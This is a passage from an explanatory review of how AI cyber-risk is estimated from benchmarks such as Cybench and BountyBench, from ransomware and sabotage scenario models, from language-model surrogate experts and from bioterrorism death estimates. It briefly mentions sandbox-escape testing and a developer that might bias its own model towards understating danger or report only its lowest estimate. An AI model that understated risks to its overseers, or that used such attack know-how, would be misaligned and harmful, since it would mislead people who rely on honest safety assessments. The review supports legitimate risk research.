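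The 2024 results support the assumption only roughly. Without hints, the models had some success on 73% of the tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes and on none of the harder ones. There was a clear upper limit, but more than a quarter of the tasks below it were not solved by any model. A joint test by the US and UK governments' AI institutes, which Murray and colleagues cite, had a similar result for five models, including OpenAI's o1. Each reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with times of up to 32 minutes. The models also solved a few tasks with longer times, but less reliably.

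The hardest task a model solves can also be an erratic measure. When Zhang and colleagues broke the tasks into smaller questions as hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six tasks and GPT-4o solved seven. The hardest task Claude solved took humans 11 minutes, while the hardest GPT-4o solved took them 52 minutes. That would put GPT-4o above the second task on the pilot's scale and Claude barely above the first, although GPT-4o solved only one more task.

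A more recent test produced a clear exception. Anthropic gave its models 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack, with some of the browser's defences removed. Almost every successful run by Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic then took those bugs out, which should have made the task harder, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without them. Anthropic tentatively suggests that Sonnet had recognised the two best bugs but couldn't exploit them, and explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

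The specialists didn't always follow the assumption either. Two of the five who judged both tasks gave a lower probability for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, even though its first solve time is almost three times as long. One said that Unbreakable needed less creativity. By assumption, a model whose hardest task is Unbreakable can also solve Network Tools, so it should be at least as useful to a criminal as a model whose hardest task is Network Tools. These two specialists seem to have judged the task itself rather than a model that can solve that task and all the easier ones.

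Researchers can check the order if they have results for each task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page reports eight models' scores on all 40 tasks and shows 24 of the tasks in a grid, with the strongest models and easiest tasks towards one corner. If the assumption held perfectly, a clean line would separate successes from failures in the grid. Where it doesn't hold, specialists could estimate the probability from a model's whole pattern of results, though this would be a more complicated question to answer.

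### What happens when models solve everything

Cybench is now too easy for the best models. In tests published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic left out the other five tasks for technical reasons. It concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about leading models. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already scored about 100% with thirty attempts at each task, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an analysis of Anthropic's report on that model.

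A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the maximum. The curve then gives all of these models the same probability, even if their abilities differ widely, so that probability is at best a minimum. The pilot's range of 40% to 65% applies to a model that can just about solve the whole benchmark, and Mythos Preview may be far beyond that point. Extending the curve wouldn't help because Cybench has no harder tasks that specialists could use to judge the next level.

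Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains why some observers mistakenly thought that Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some had seen results for an early version, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly completed, which left little room to show that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better at developing exploits. Small errors also matter more when scores are near the maximum. Anthropic corrected its earlier Cybench scores after finding that the grader had rejected some right answers.

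The curve is still useful for weaker models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, a coding model, with three others whose weights are public. Models with public weights deserve attention because users can remove their safeguards. The four models solved between 17% and 27% of Cybench, well inside the range that the specialists considered. These low scores show the limits of only these four models, although the report takes them as a sign of the limits of frontier models. Reading the scores straight off the curve would overestimate the models, because the report counts a task as solved if the model succeeds once in ten attempts, whereas Murray and colleagues' question to the experts requires more than nine successes in ten. For gpt-oss-120b, an error in the other direction is possible, because it sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the task.

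Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks to uplift studies partly because, they argued, benchmarks last longer. Their paper came out in December 2025, and within about four months a model had solved all the Cybench tasks it was given. Benchmarks are still cheaper to run on many models than uplift studies, but they may not last much longer.

### Tests that have taken Cybench's place

One alternative, CyberGym, tests models on flaws in real software. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model gets a general description of a known vulnerability in an open-source project and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the benchmark can still separate these models, though perhaps not for long. The tasks are closer to an attacker's work than contest puzzles are, but a real attacker doesn't start with a description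 of the flaw.

A cyber range is a simulated network with weaknesses found in real organisations, such as outdated software and reused passwords. It tests a whole attack instead of a single skill. The AI model has to move from one computer to the next until it reaches a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had finished that range. The same version failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

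Ranges suit the expert question better than Cybench in one respect. An attacker who must go through one computer to reach the next can't complete the later stage without the earlier one, so the order of difficulty is partly built in. Ranges also partly address group B's complaint, because the model has to handle many connected problems. But the range that Mythos Preview finished had no active defenders and little monitoring. The testers concluded that the model could attack small company networks with weak security, which doesn't establish its chances against an S&P 500 company.

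A newer version of Mythos has also completed all the attack simulations, or ranges, of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The institute also estimates the length of the longest cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. This scale has no fixed maximum, but testers need tasks long enough to find a model's limit, and they no longer have such tasks for the newest models.

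Each new test also needs a new curve. The specialists' answers about Cybench don't transfer to a cyber range, so somebody has to repeat the questions for every step of the scenario. Test-makers could keep the new curve useful for longer by adding levels that no current model can reach, such as the same network with monitoring, then with security staff who respond to the attack. Specialists could estimate the probabilities for those levels before any model reaches them.

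## Results from nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The pilot study covered one step of one attack. In their December 2025 cyber report, Murray and colleagues applied the full method to nine complete scenarios, using scores on Cybench and BountyBench as the key risk indicators.

Human specialists estimated the uplift from AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by simulating five security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The baselines in all nine scenarios rest on published data and human review.

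### The attackers and their victims

| Scenario | Attackers | Typical victim and aim |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | One amateur with up to $1,000 | A small firm or regional bank; redirecting the payment of a genuine invoice |
| Data theft | One to three people with about $10,000 | A clinic, law firm or school; threatening to publish private data |
| Selling access | One to three people with about $10,000 | A firm with 50–250 staff; stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
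| Flooding a service | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | A bank, shop or telecoms company; disruption, sometimes for a ransom |
| Ransomware, small company | About ten people with $1 million | A firm with 75–250 staff; a ransom of about $100,000 |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten people with $1 million | A firm with hundreds to a few thousand staff; a ransom of about $1 million |
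| Sabotage, small facility | A leading state hacking organisation | A regional electricity company; cutting off tens of thousands of customers |
| Sabotage, large facility | A leading state hacking organisation | A multi-state electricity company; cutting off about a million customers |
| Espionage | A leading state's top-priority cyber unit | A large weapons and aerospace contractor; stealing designs and source code |

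The baseline for ransomware attacks on small companies shows how much guesswork goes into these models. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger gang. They assumed that about 200 of these had around ten members, and that 40% of the 200 attacked companies of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those 80 groups both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of the remaining 32 broke in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, which left about ten groups.

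There were three estimates of how many attacks each group attempts per year: 150 based on the staff time needed for an attack, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 based on a guess at how often a group needs a payout to stay motivated. The final estimate was 200.

Multiplying their most likely values for the steps gives each attack a 6.4% chance of technical success, and they assumed that 30% of victims then pay. Ten groups making a total of 2,000 attempts a year would therefore succeed against about 128 companies and collect about 38 ransoms. At $100,000 each, the ransoms would total $3.8 million a year, not counting recovery costs.

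Plausible estimates range from one to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, for a total of 75 to 20,000 attempts. Ransoms also change quickly. Affiliates of LockBit, one of the two real gangs on which the scenario is based, collected about $30,000 on average in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025. Errors in these estimates distort the dollar figures more than the multiples of the baseline.

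To save the specialists' time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. AI can't improve any one of these steps much, but four of them in this scenario can still fail, and their probabilities of success multiply to about 59%. An AI model that made all four certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success by a factor of 1.7, but the scenario model doesn't include this effect.

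### BountyBench and the three capability settings

In BountyBench, an AI model can try to detect, exploit or patch each software flaw. Murray and colleagues used the detection tasks, which they considered the hardest and the most relevant to their scenarios. The reward paid for finding each flaw was a poor guide to difficulty, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, using the three methods from the methodology paper and an estimate of how long a human would need. They combined the four rankings with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its place in each ranking, and had a cybersecurity expert rank some of the tasks as a check. The final ranking has 47 entries, although the main text of the cyber report puts the number of vulnerabilities at 40.

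The researchers then calculated risk at three levels of AI capability:

- **Baseline:** attackers have no AI model that can solve even the easiest of the benchmark tasks.
- **State of the art:** attackers have an AI model with the best scores the researchers knew of in October 2025. These were 55% on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by OpenAI's Codex CLI running the o3 model.
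- **Saturated:** attackers have an AI model that can reliably solve the tasks in both benchmarks.

The researchers had to improvise a way to convert the BountyBench score into a level of difficulty. Codex had solved five detection tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by difficulty, and these ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the researchers treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. Under the same rule, an AI model that solved only the hardest task, number 47, would count as able to solve the nine easiest.

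Murray and colleagues point out that the procedure has errors in both directions. Codex had three attempts at each task, which inflates its score, while the public leaderboard lacked results for newer AI models.

"State of the art" also means something different for the human panel, which considered only five tasks from each benchmark. On Cybench, the panel's level is a task that the first human team solved in 11 minutes, while the level for the language model's estimates is a task that took 43 minutes. On BountyBench, the panel's level is a flaw in a program called LibreChat. The cyber report ranks this flaw 13th in one passage and 16th in a table, and the full ranking supports 16th. If 16th is correct, the researchers' rule would have selected a much easier task, ranked third, and the panel's BountyBench estimates assume a more capable AI model than the researchers intended.

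### The human panel

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario has ten factors that AI might change, and each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five benchmark tasks per factor. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, as in the pilot, but made both rounds of estimates in their own time and met only for the discussion, in an online workshop.

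The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the ransom, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the explanation may be purely mathematical, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.67 at most, while an expert can predict ten times as many criminals.

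Experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. On the number of groups, some argued that the main barrier isn't technical. For example, LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang needs a reputation that makes its threats credible. Others thought that newcomers could use old ransomware code without joining a gang, especially where the rule of law is weak. On the number of attempts, some expected AI to save a lot of time in finding flaws and writing exploits. Others countered that groups might not want to launch more attacks because doing so might draw too much attention.

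The probability that a victim pays was among the most disputed. Many experts found it hard to infer anything about payment from a hacking benchmark, since an AI model that is good at coding may be no better at negotiating. Some thought that AI could find more damaging data or write more persuasive threats. Others replied that payment depends mostly on company policy, and that professional negotiators would outclass the AI.

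The researchers also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when their views were unusual. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the stated range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they were far from the average as when they were close to it. This check doesn't measure accuracy, because a confident outlier could be right and the rest of the group wrong.

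A few answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to a factor, as if the AI model's capability made no difference.

The panel's estimates of total risk were also heavily skewed. The mean was above the upper quartile, so at least three-quarters of the simulated results were lower than the mean. Each round of the simulation uses one randomly chosen expert's answers, so a single pessimist can raise the mean considerably. If eight experts expected risk to double and the ninth expected it to rise twentyfold, the mean would be a fourfold increase, which none of them predicted.

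### More risk in seven of the nine scenarios

With state-of-the-art AI, expected yearly damage was above the baseline in seven scenarios and below it in the other two, espionage and large-company ransomware. The two lower estimates may reflect how the language model makes estimates more than they reflect crime. Estimates were higher at saturation than at the state of the art. Murray and colleagues present the multiples in bar charts and mainly discuss which ones rise and which are largest.

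The estimates can rise steeply between the two levels because an attack's chance of success can rise sharply once AI overcomes a bottleneck. In the sabotage scenario for a large facility, for example, the AI of 2025 couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, according to the language model's reasoning, but an AI model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase in estimated risk at the state of the art. The language model's rationale was that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Neither benchmark tests these abilities, so the estimate seems to depend more on the language model's general knowledge of AI than on the scores. This undermines the use of the score as a key risk indicator for phishing, because an AI model could become much more persuasive without solving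 any more hacking tasks, and the estimated risk would stay the same.

The increase in risk did not consistently rise or fall with the attackers' skill. The scenarios also differ in target and method, so this doesn't show that skill is irrelevant. Testing the effect of skill would require several scenarios with the same target and method but attackers of different skill.

### Success, volume and target uplift

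Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can help attackers. Success uplift, which they call "efficacy uplift", is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. If AI raised the 6.4% chance of success in the ransomware example to 9.6%, success uplift would be 1.5. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks, which is the number of actors times the number of attempts each makes.

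State-of-the-art AI raised the chance of success in every scenario except data theft and espionage. The number of attacks increased most in phishing and data theft. This increase is an important reason that risk rose in the data theft scenario even though the chance of success did not. In large-company ransomware, the chance of success rose but total risk fell, partly because the language model predicted that AI would hinder criminals in setting and negotiating the ransom.

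Target uplift is the extent to which AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. It has no formula, so the researchers compared the two pairs of scenarios with small and large targets. They found no clear sign of target uplift for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking small companies increased but the number attacking large ones hardly changed.

The results for sabotage were mixed. As AI approached saturation, the number of attackers grew more for large facilities than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less. A ratio also can't measure the most worrying kind of target uplift. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, any increase from that baseline of zero is infinite in proportional terms.

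### Which factors drive the increase

Murray and colleagues divided the change in risk among the four factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Because the factors multiply, the calculation uses logarithms. For example, if AI doubles the chance of success, raises the number of groups by half and changes nothing else, harm triples, and the chance of success accounts for log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%, of the increase. A factor that falls gets a negative share.

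No factor dominated across the scenarios, and the largest contributor in one could be insignificant or even negative in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, because the language model predicted that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit it. A factor's share doesn't show the size of the total change, so a 63% share could be of a tripling or of a 3% rise.

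According to the researchers' summary, the steps of an attack where AI helps most are getting in, running malicious code and causing the final disruption. The detailed results also include gaining higher privileges and moving through the network. AI doesn't help consistently even at these steps, and in some scenarios it lowers the chance of getting in.

Records of real misuse can't yet confirm this ranking. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that their users had collectively used AI for all 14 of MITRE's tactics. But criminals may often use AI at a step where it saves them only a little work.

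### What the results are good for

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn readers not to treat them as a forecast or use the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can still help with relative judgements, such as which risks deserve attention first. This seems too generous for comparisons between scenarios, which differ in the quality of their baseline data and in how closely the benchmarks match the attack. A higher multiple for phishing than for sabotage may partly reflect those differences. A comparison within one scenario, with the same baseline and estimators, is safer.

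The scenario models are more useful for finding out what to measure next. The phishing result and the panel's trouble with ransom payments both suggest a need for tests of persuasion and negotiation. But Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so even knowing one of them exactly, such as the number of criminal groups, would leave most of that uncertainty in place.

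Critics can also correct specific assumptions in a written model. Someone with better police data could raise the number of ransomware groups from ten to 30 and see how the dollar estimate changes. A developer couldn't responsibly use the estimate to show that it is within a risk tolerance, because an error of that size would triple the result.

Readers have challenged the models' structure as well as their numbers. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong forum post about the work, one reader objected that the models leave out how profits attract attackers and how losses lead victims to improve their defences. The modellers accepted this limitation but doubted that asking experts to estimate the total directly would be better, because experts already interpret narrow questions differently and might imagine quite different scenarios when asked a broad one. They also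 said they were taking a much more qualitative approach to loss of control, although the methodology paper had expected the numerical method to apply to that risk.

The "state of the art" results are now out of date. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it, so the saturated setting is the closer match for factors linked to Cybench. Updating those factors requires no new expert estimates because the experts already considered that level. Updating the factors linked to BountyBench requires task-by-task results for the newer AI models.

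## Language models in place of human experts

Human specialists judged only one of the nine cyber scenarios, so most of the results depend on how well a language model can replace them. A surrogate expert is a language model that researchers prompt for the estimates a specialist would otherwise give. Murray and colleagues' methodology uses surrogates because few people are experts in both AI and the relevant field of risk.

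The work is also slow, and a single scenario can take specialists weeks or months. Each member of the ransomware panel had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds. If all nine scenarios were this large, nine specialists would have to produce 8,100 estimates, each with a range and a reason. They would have to repeat much of this work for every new benchmark.

### How the simulated panel works

For the cyber scenarios, Murray and colleagues wrote five profiles of security experts and gave each to a separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later adapted these profiles for their own tests in *Scalable Delphi*. Their panel consists of a defensive specialist, a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory, an academic who studies AI security, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

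Each simulated expert goes through the same steps for every factor and benchmark task:

1. It receives the factor's baseline value and a description of the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model can solve.
2. It breaks the task down into the steps needed to solve it and rates their difficulty.
3. It considers what an AI model with that ability could do for the attacker, and gives a first estimate.
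4. It analyses the range around that estimate and what the range would imply.
5. It gives its final estimate and range.

Murray and colleagues tried a second round of estimates, as they had with the human panel, but it didn't noticeably improve the results, so they used only one round.

The human expert who reviews these estimates should catch a wildly wrong one, but could easily miss several modest errors in the same direction. If the estimates of the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success are each half the correct value, each may look plausible, but the resulting estimate of yearly harm will be an eighth of the correct figure.

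### Comparison with the human panel

Murray and colleagues compared the human and language-model panels on ransomware attacks against small companies, the only scenario both had judged. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were often lower, by up to 70%.

Because the factors multiply, gaps of this size compound. If two quantities are each 70% too low, the estimate of yearly harm is too low by a factor of about 11 (1 ÷ 0.3<sup>2</sup>). The human panel predicted much larger increases in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. In a hypothetical case with baseline damage of $10 million a year and a limit of $40 million, a release would be within the limit if a language model predicted a doubling, to $20 million,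 but over it if a human panel predicted a twentyfold increase, to $200 million.

A few very high estimates from the human panel may account for much of the gap, so the panel isn't necessarily right. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have systematically underestimated total risk, in which case the totals for the other eight scenarios are also too low.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This could be real agreement, or the five profiles may have been too similar. As the hypothetical AI model became more capable, the human panel became less certain and gave more weight to extreme outcomes, which is sensible because nobody has seen what criminals would do with such a model. The language model's uncertainty did not follow this pattern.

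Some harder tasks also received lower estimates than easier ones, even though the AI model in the prompt could solve all the easier tasks too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have responded to how relevant a task was to the attack, or that it may have judged difficulty better than they did when ranking the tasks. The human panel's estimates rose more steadily, but this may not reflect better judgement. The experts saw all the tasks together and may have felt inclined to raise each estimate, as some participants in the pilot did.

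### Why AI appeared to reduce risk

In the espionage and large-company ransomware scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with the best AI of 2025 than with no useful AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's written explanations, in which it predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers and sometimes mislead them. For espionage, the model also predicted that a leading state unit could probably limit such problems, but small reductions in several factors still added up to a large reduction in the estimated risk.

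The second reason is a side effect of the method. The baseline ranges were often wide and lopsided, with a small chance of very high values. The language model received these ranges but often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average even when the best guess stayed the same or rose.

In the earlier invented example, damage per success ranges from $0.1 million to $1.7 million and peaks at $0.3 million, so its mean is $0.5 million. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI will make attacks slightly more damaging, and gives a best guess of $0.33 million with a range of $0.2 million to $0.5 million. The new mean is (0.2 + 4 × 0.33 + 0.5) / 6, or about $0.34 million. The mean has fallen by a third even though the best guess has risen by 10%. If the means for the numbers of groups and attempts also fell by a third, yearly harm would fall by about 70%, even though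 every best guess had risen.

The apparent reductions are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders spies or ransomware gangs. The same effect lowered some factors in the scenarios on data theft, selling access and flooding a service. Increases in other factors outweighed it there, but the estimated overall increases are probably too small. One remedy would be to have the language model also estimate the baseline, using the same prompts, so that any tendency to give narrow ranges affects both sides of the comparison.

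### A question with two readings

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with two other language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. They too found that the simulated panels agreed well with the humans on probabilities and less well on quantities. Unlike in the earlier study, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the numbers of groups and attempts than the human panel did when the AI model was very capable, and GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human answers. This difference from the earlier result may be partly because Lorenz and Fritz compared medians, which a few extreme human answers hardly affect.

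Both of Lorenz and Fritz's panels of simulated experts gave strangely low estimates of the ransom, below the level without AI. The briefing had said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the amount when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that figure for the hardest task.

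The mistaken starting point is exactly 70% below the correct one, and 70% is also the largest gap Murray and colleagues report between their language model and the human panel. This may be a coincidence, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have misread the question in the same way. The ransom was also one of the factors that fell in the large-company scenario. Rerunning both scenarios with the clearer wording would show how much of the apparent caution came from a misunderstanding.

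Human experts misread questions too, as two did in the pilot study. But a language model's mistake is easier to correct because researchers can reword the question and ask again without reconvening a panel.

Readers can't always tell from an explanation what an estimate depends on. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model label every explanation, human and simulated, with 11 patterns of reasoning, such as an appeal to technical limits or to the baseline. These patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates than the panel and task alone.

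### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement with human experts is useful evidence only if the experts are right. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records) expected certain AI capabilities relevant to biological risk to appear no earlier than 2030. Further research indicated that some of these capabilities already existed, so a language model that matched the forecasters perfectly would also have been wrong.

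Experts may also disagree so much that a language model can't match them all. In the pilot study, the two groups of specialists differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the five Cybench tasks. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of those from group A, the group with the higher estimates, so they must have differed from group B's by at least 11.6 points on average. Claude Opus 4.1 generally gave higher estimates than either group. According to Murray and colleagues, however, earlier experiments by Quarks and others at SaferAI had produced estimates that resembled those of the more conservative human experts. The choice of language model and prompts seems to determine which experts' estimates a simulated panel will match.

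Lorenz and Fritz tested the simulated panel's accuracy directly by using AI systems' scores on three cyber benchmarks, where the answers were known. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The table compares the panel's average error, in percentage points, with the error from simply guessing the average of the other systems' scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Simple guess |
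|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good results, and two models with public weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. The panels were accurate mostly because they knew the names of the AI systems. Without the names, their estimates for Cybench and CyberGym no longer rose with the true scores, and a description of the benchmark alone hardly helped. The panels evidently had a good idea of which AI systems are strong, but they can't work out from that how many criminals would start using such a system, or how many more attacks those criminals would make.

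In the test, the simulated experts' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so many ranges were too narrow. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden system had outperformed every system shown to the panel. The scenario models require this kind of extrapolation to estimate the effects of an AI model more capable than any that exists.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 with strong warming, the specialists' median was 120 millimetres and both language models' medians were about 65. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 observations from after 2018, its estimates fell by 11% to 28%, moving even further from the specialists' answer for that case. The added evidence may well have made the estimates more accurate. If so, judging the model by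 its agreement with specialists would have meant treating an improvement as a failure.

Hullman and Broska (2026) find little consensus on how to show that AI surrogates are valid for studying human behaviour. They call one common approach "validate-then-simulate". Murray and colleagues did something similar, comparing a simulated panel with humans on one scenario and relying on it for eight others. Good agreement on ransomware is weak evidence that the panel and humans would agree on espionage, where attackers are much more secretive and the public record is thinner.

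### What forecasting records can show

Lorenz and Fritz cite studies from 2024 in which language models approached the accuracy of human crowds in predicting events, either by looking up relevant information or by pooling the answers of several models. Murray and colleagues expect forecasting skill to improve with general ability, and argue that a model only has to match human forecasters to be useful, because it is much faster and cheaper.

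A forecasting record is only indirect evidence, though, because the answers to forecasting questions eventually become known. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of 200 events, about 60 should happen, and a count will show whether they did. Questions that resolve within a few months also let researchers quickly find and correct a model's errors. Recent news often contains strong clues to the answer.

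A scenario model instead requires an estimate of how often a certain kind of criminal group would succeed at one step of an attack if it had an AI model of a certain ability. Nobody will observe that rate directly, and a single successful attack is compatible with almost any value. Even if researchers could watch 100 comparable attempts, the standard error would be nearly five percentage points, so they could barely distinguish a 30% chance from a 40% one. Often the AI model doesn't exist yet, and by the time it does, the defences and the criminals will have changed too.

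A language model could therefore have an excellent record of forecasting elections and interest rates and still be wrong about ransomware. Forecasting questions about cybercrime, such as the number of ransomware victims in the next quarter, would be a closer test. They would measure a model's knowledge of the baseline level of cybercrime, but not its judgement of how much AI adds to it.

### Five profiles of one model

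A panel of human experts is useful partly because its members have different knowledge and make different mistakes. Five experts simulated by the same language model all draw on the same training data. Giving each one a different profile may change which facts the model emphasises, but if the data contain few reports of failed attacks, all five will lack the same information.

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the profiles mattered in the ransomware study. In the first round, estimates from different profiles on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same profile on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the difference between profiles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. In the pilot study, replacing the five profiles with five identical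 "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

Adding more profiles does little to improve the average when their errors are correlated. If n estimates have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With an illustrative ρ of 0.8, five profiles would be equivalent to about 1.19 independent estimates, and 50 profiles to about 1.24. Using models from several developers should help more, although developers train their models on much of the same public text. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the disagreement between models and by the spread of first-round estimates, because the spread after discussion is misleadingly small.

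Their study isn't fully independent of SaferAI's work, since Fritz also co-authored the cyber report. But the study's finding about profiles counts against SaferAI's design, which used one language model for all five experts.

### Judging risk with a developer's own model

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the AI model whose Cybench score defined the "state of the art" in the cyber report, so it was in effect estimating how much an AI model with its own hacking ability would help criminals. Its training data predated its release, so any accounts of AI-assisted crime in that data concerned earlier and mostly weaker models. This may be one reason it predicted that current AI would hinder attackers.

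A developer that used its own model to show that a release was within its risk tolerance would have a conflict of interest. It could train the model, even unintentionally, to describe AI as less dangerous. It could also try several models, profiles and wordings and report the lowest estimate. Each new attempt takes weeks with human experts but is quick and cheap with surrogates. Lorenz and Fritz value this ease of repetition for keeping estimates up to date, but it also makes selective reporting easier.

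The developer could reduce this by committing to the language models, profiles and prompts before it knows the new model's test results, and by publishing every run. Better still, an outside body could make the estimates using models from several companies. When those models disagree as much as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did about the number of attackers, the developer should compare the higher estimate with its limit, at least until human specialists have examined the disagreement.

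## Estimates for biological attacks and computer worms

SaferAI's cyber models mostly cover frequent attacks. Other researchers have used evaluation results to estimate the risk of much rarer and larger disasters: deliberate epidemics and computer worms that destroy data worldwide. Their estimates all come from people, not language models.

### From a laboratory result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly risk that a "lone wolf" causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. A lone wolf is an individual or a group of up to five people who aren't acting for a state or a terrorist organisation.

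Righetti, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, starts from two hypothetical evaluation results. In the first, a randomized trial finds that AI raises the share of people with a STEM bachelor's degree who can complete a difficult virus synthesis within three months from 1% to 11%. In the second, a panel of national security judges gives attack plans made with AI help an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

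Six factors connect these results to deaths. Four of them differ among three groups of people. The arrows show what Righetti changes when AI reaches both results.

| Factor | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | People with a STEM bachelor's degree | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to do the synthesis | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
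| Share of these who would also succeed outside a proper laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share "caught or stopped", but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. The fifth factor is a 20% chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the sixth is an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does.

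With AI, the number of people capable of an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, expected deaths would be about 50,000 a year. All of these estimates assume no new safeguards.

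The 14,000 figure is the median of the simulation's results. The mean must be much higher because the range extends so far upwards. If the results were lognormally distributed, as is often assumed for quantities that vary this widely, the mean would be about four times the median. A developer with a limit on expected deaths would have to use the mean.

### Where the sevenfold increase comes from

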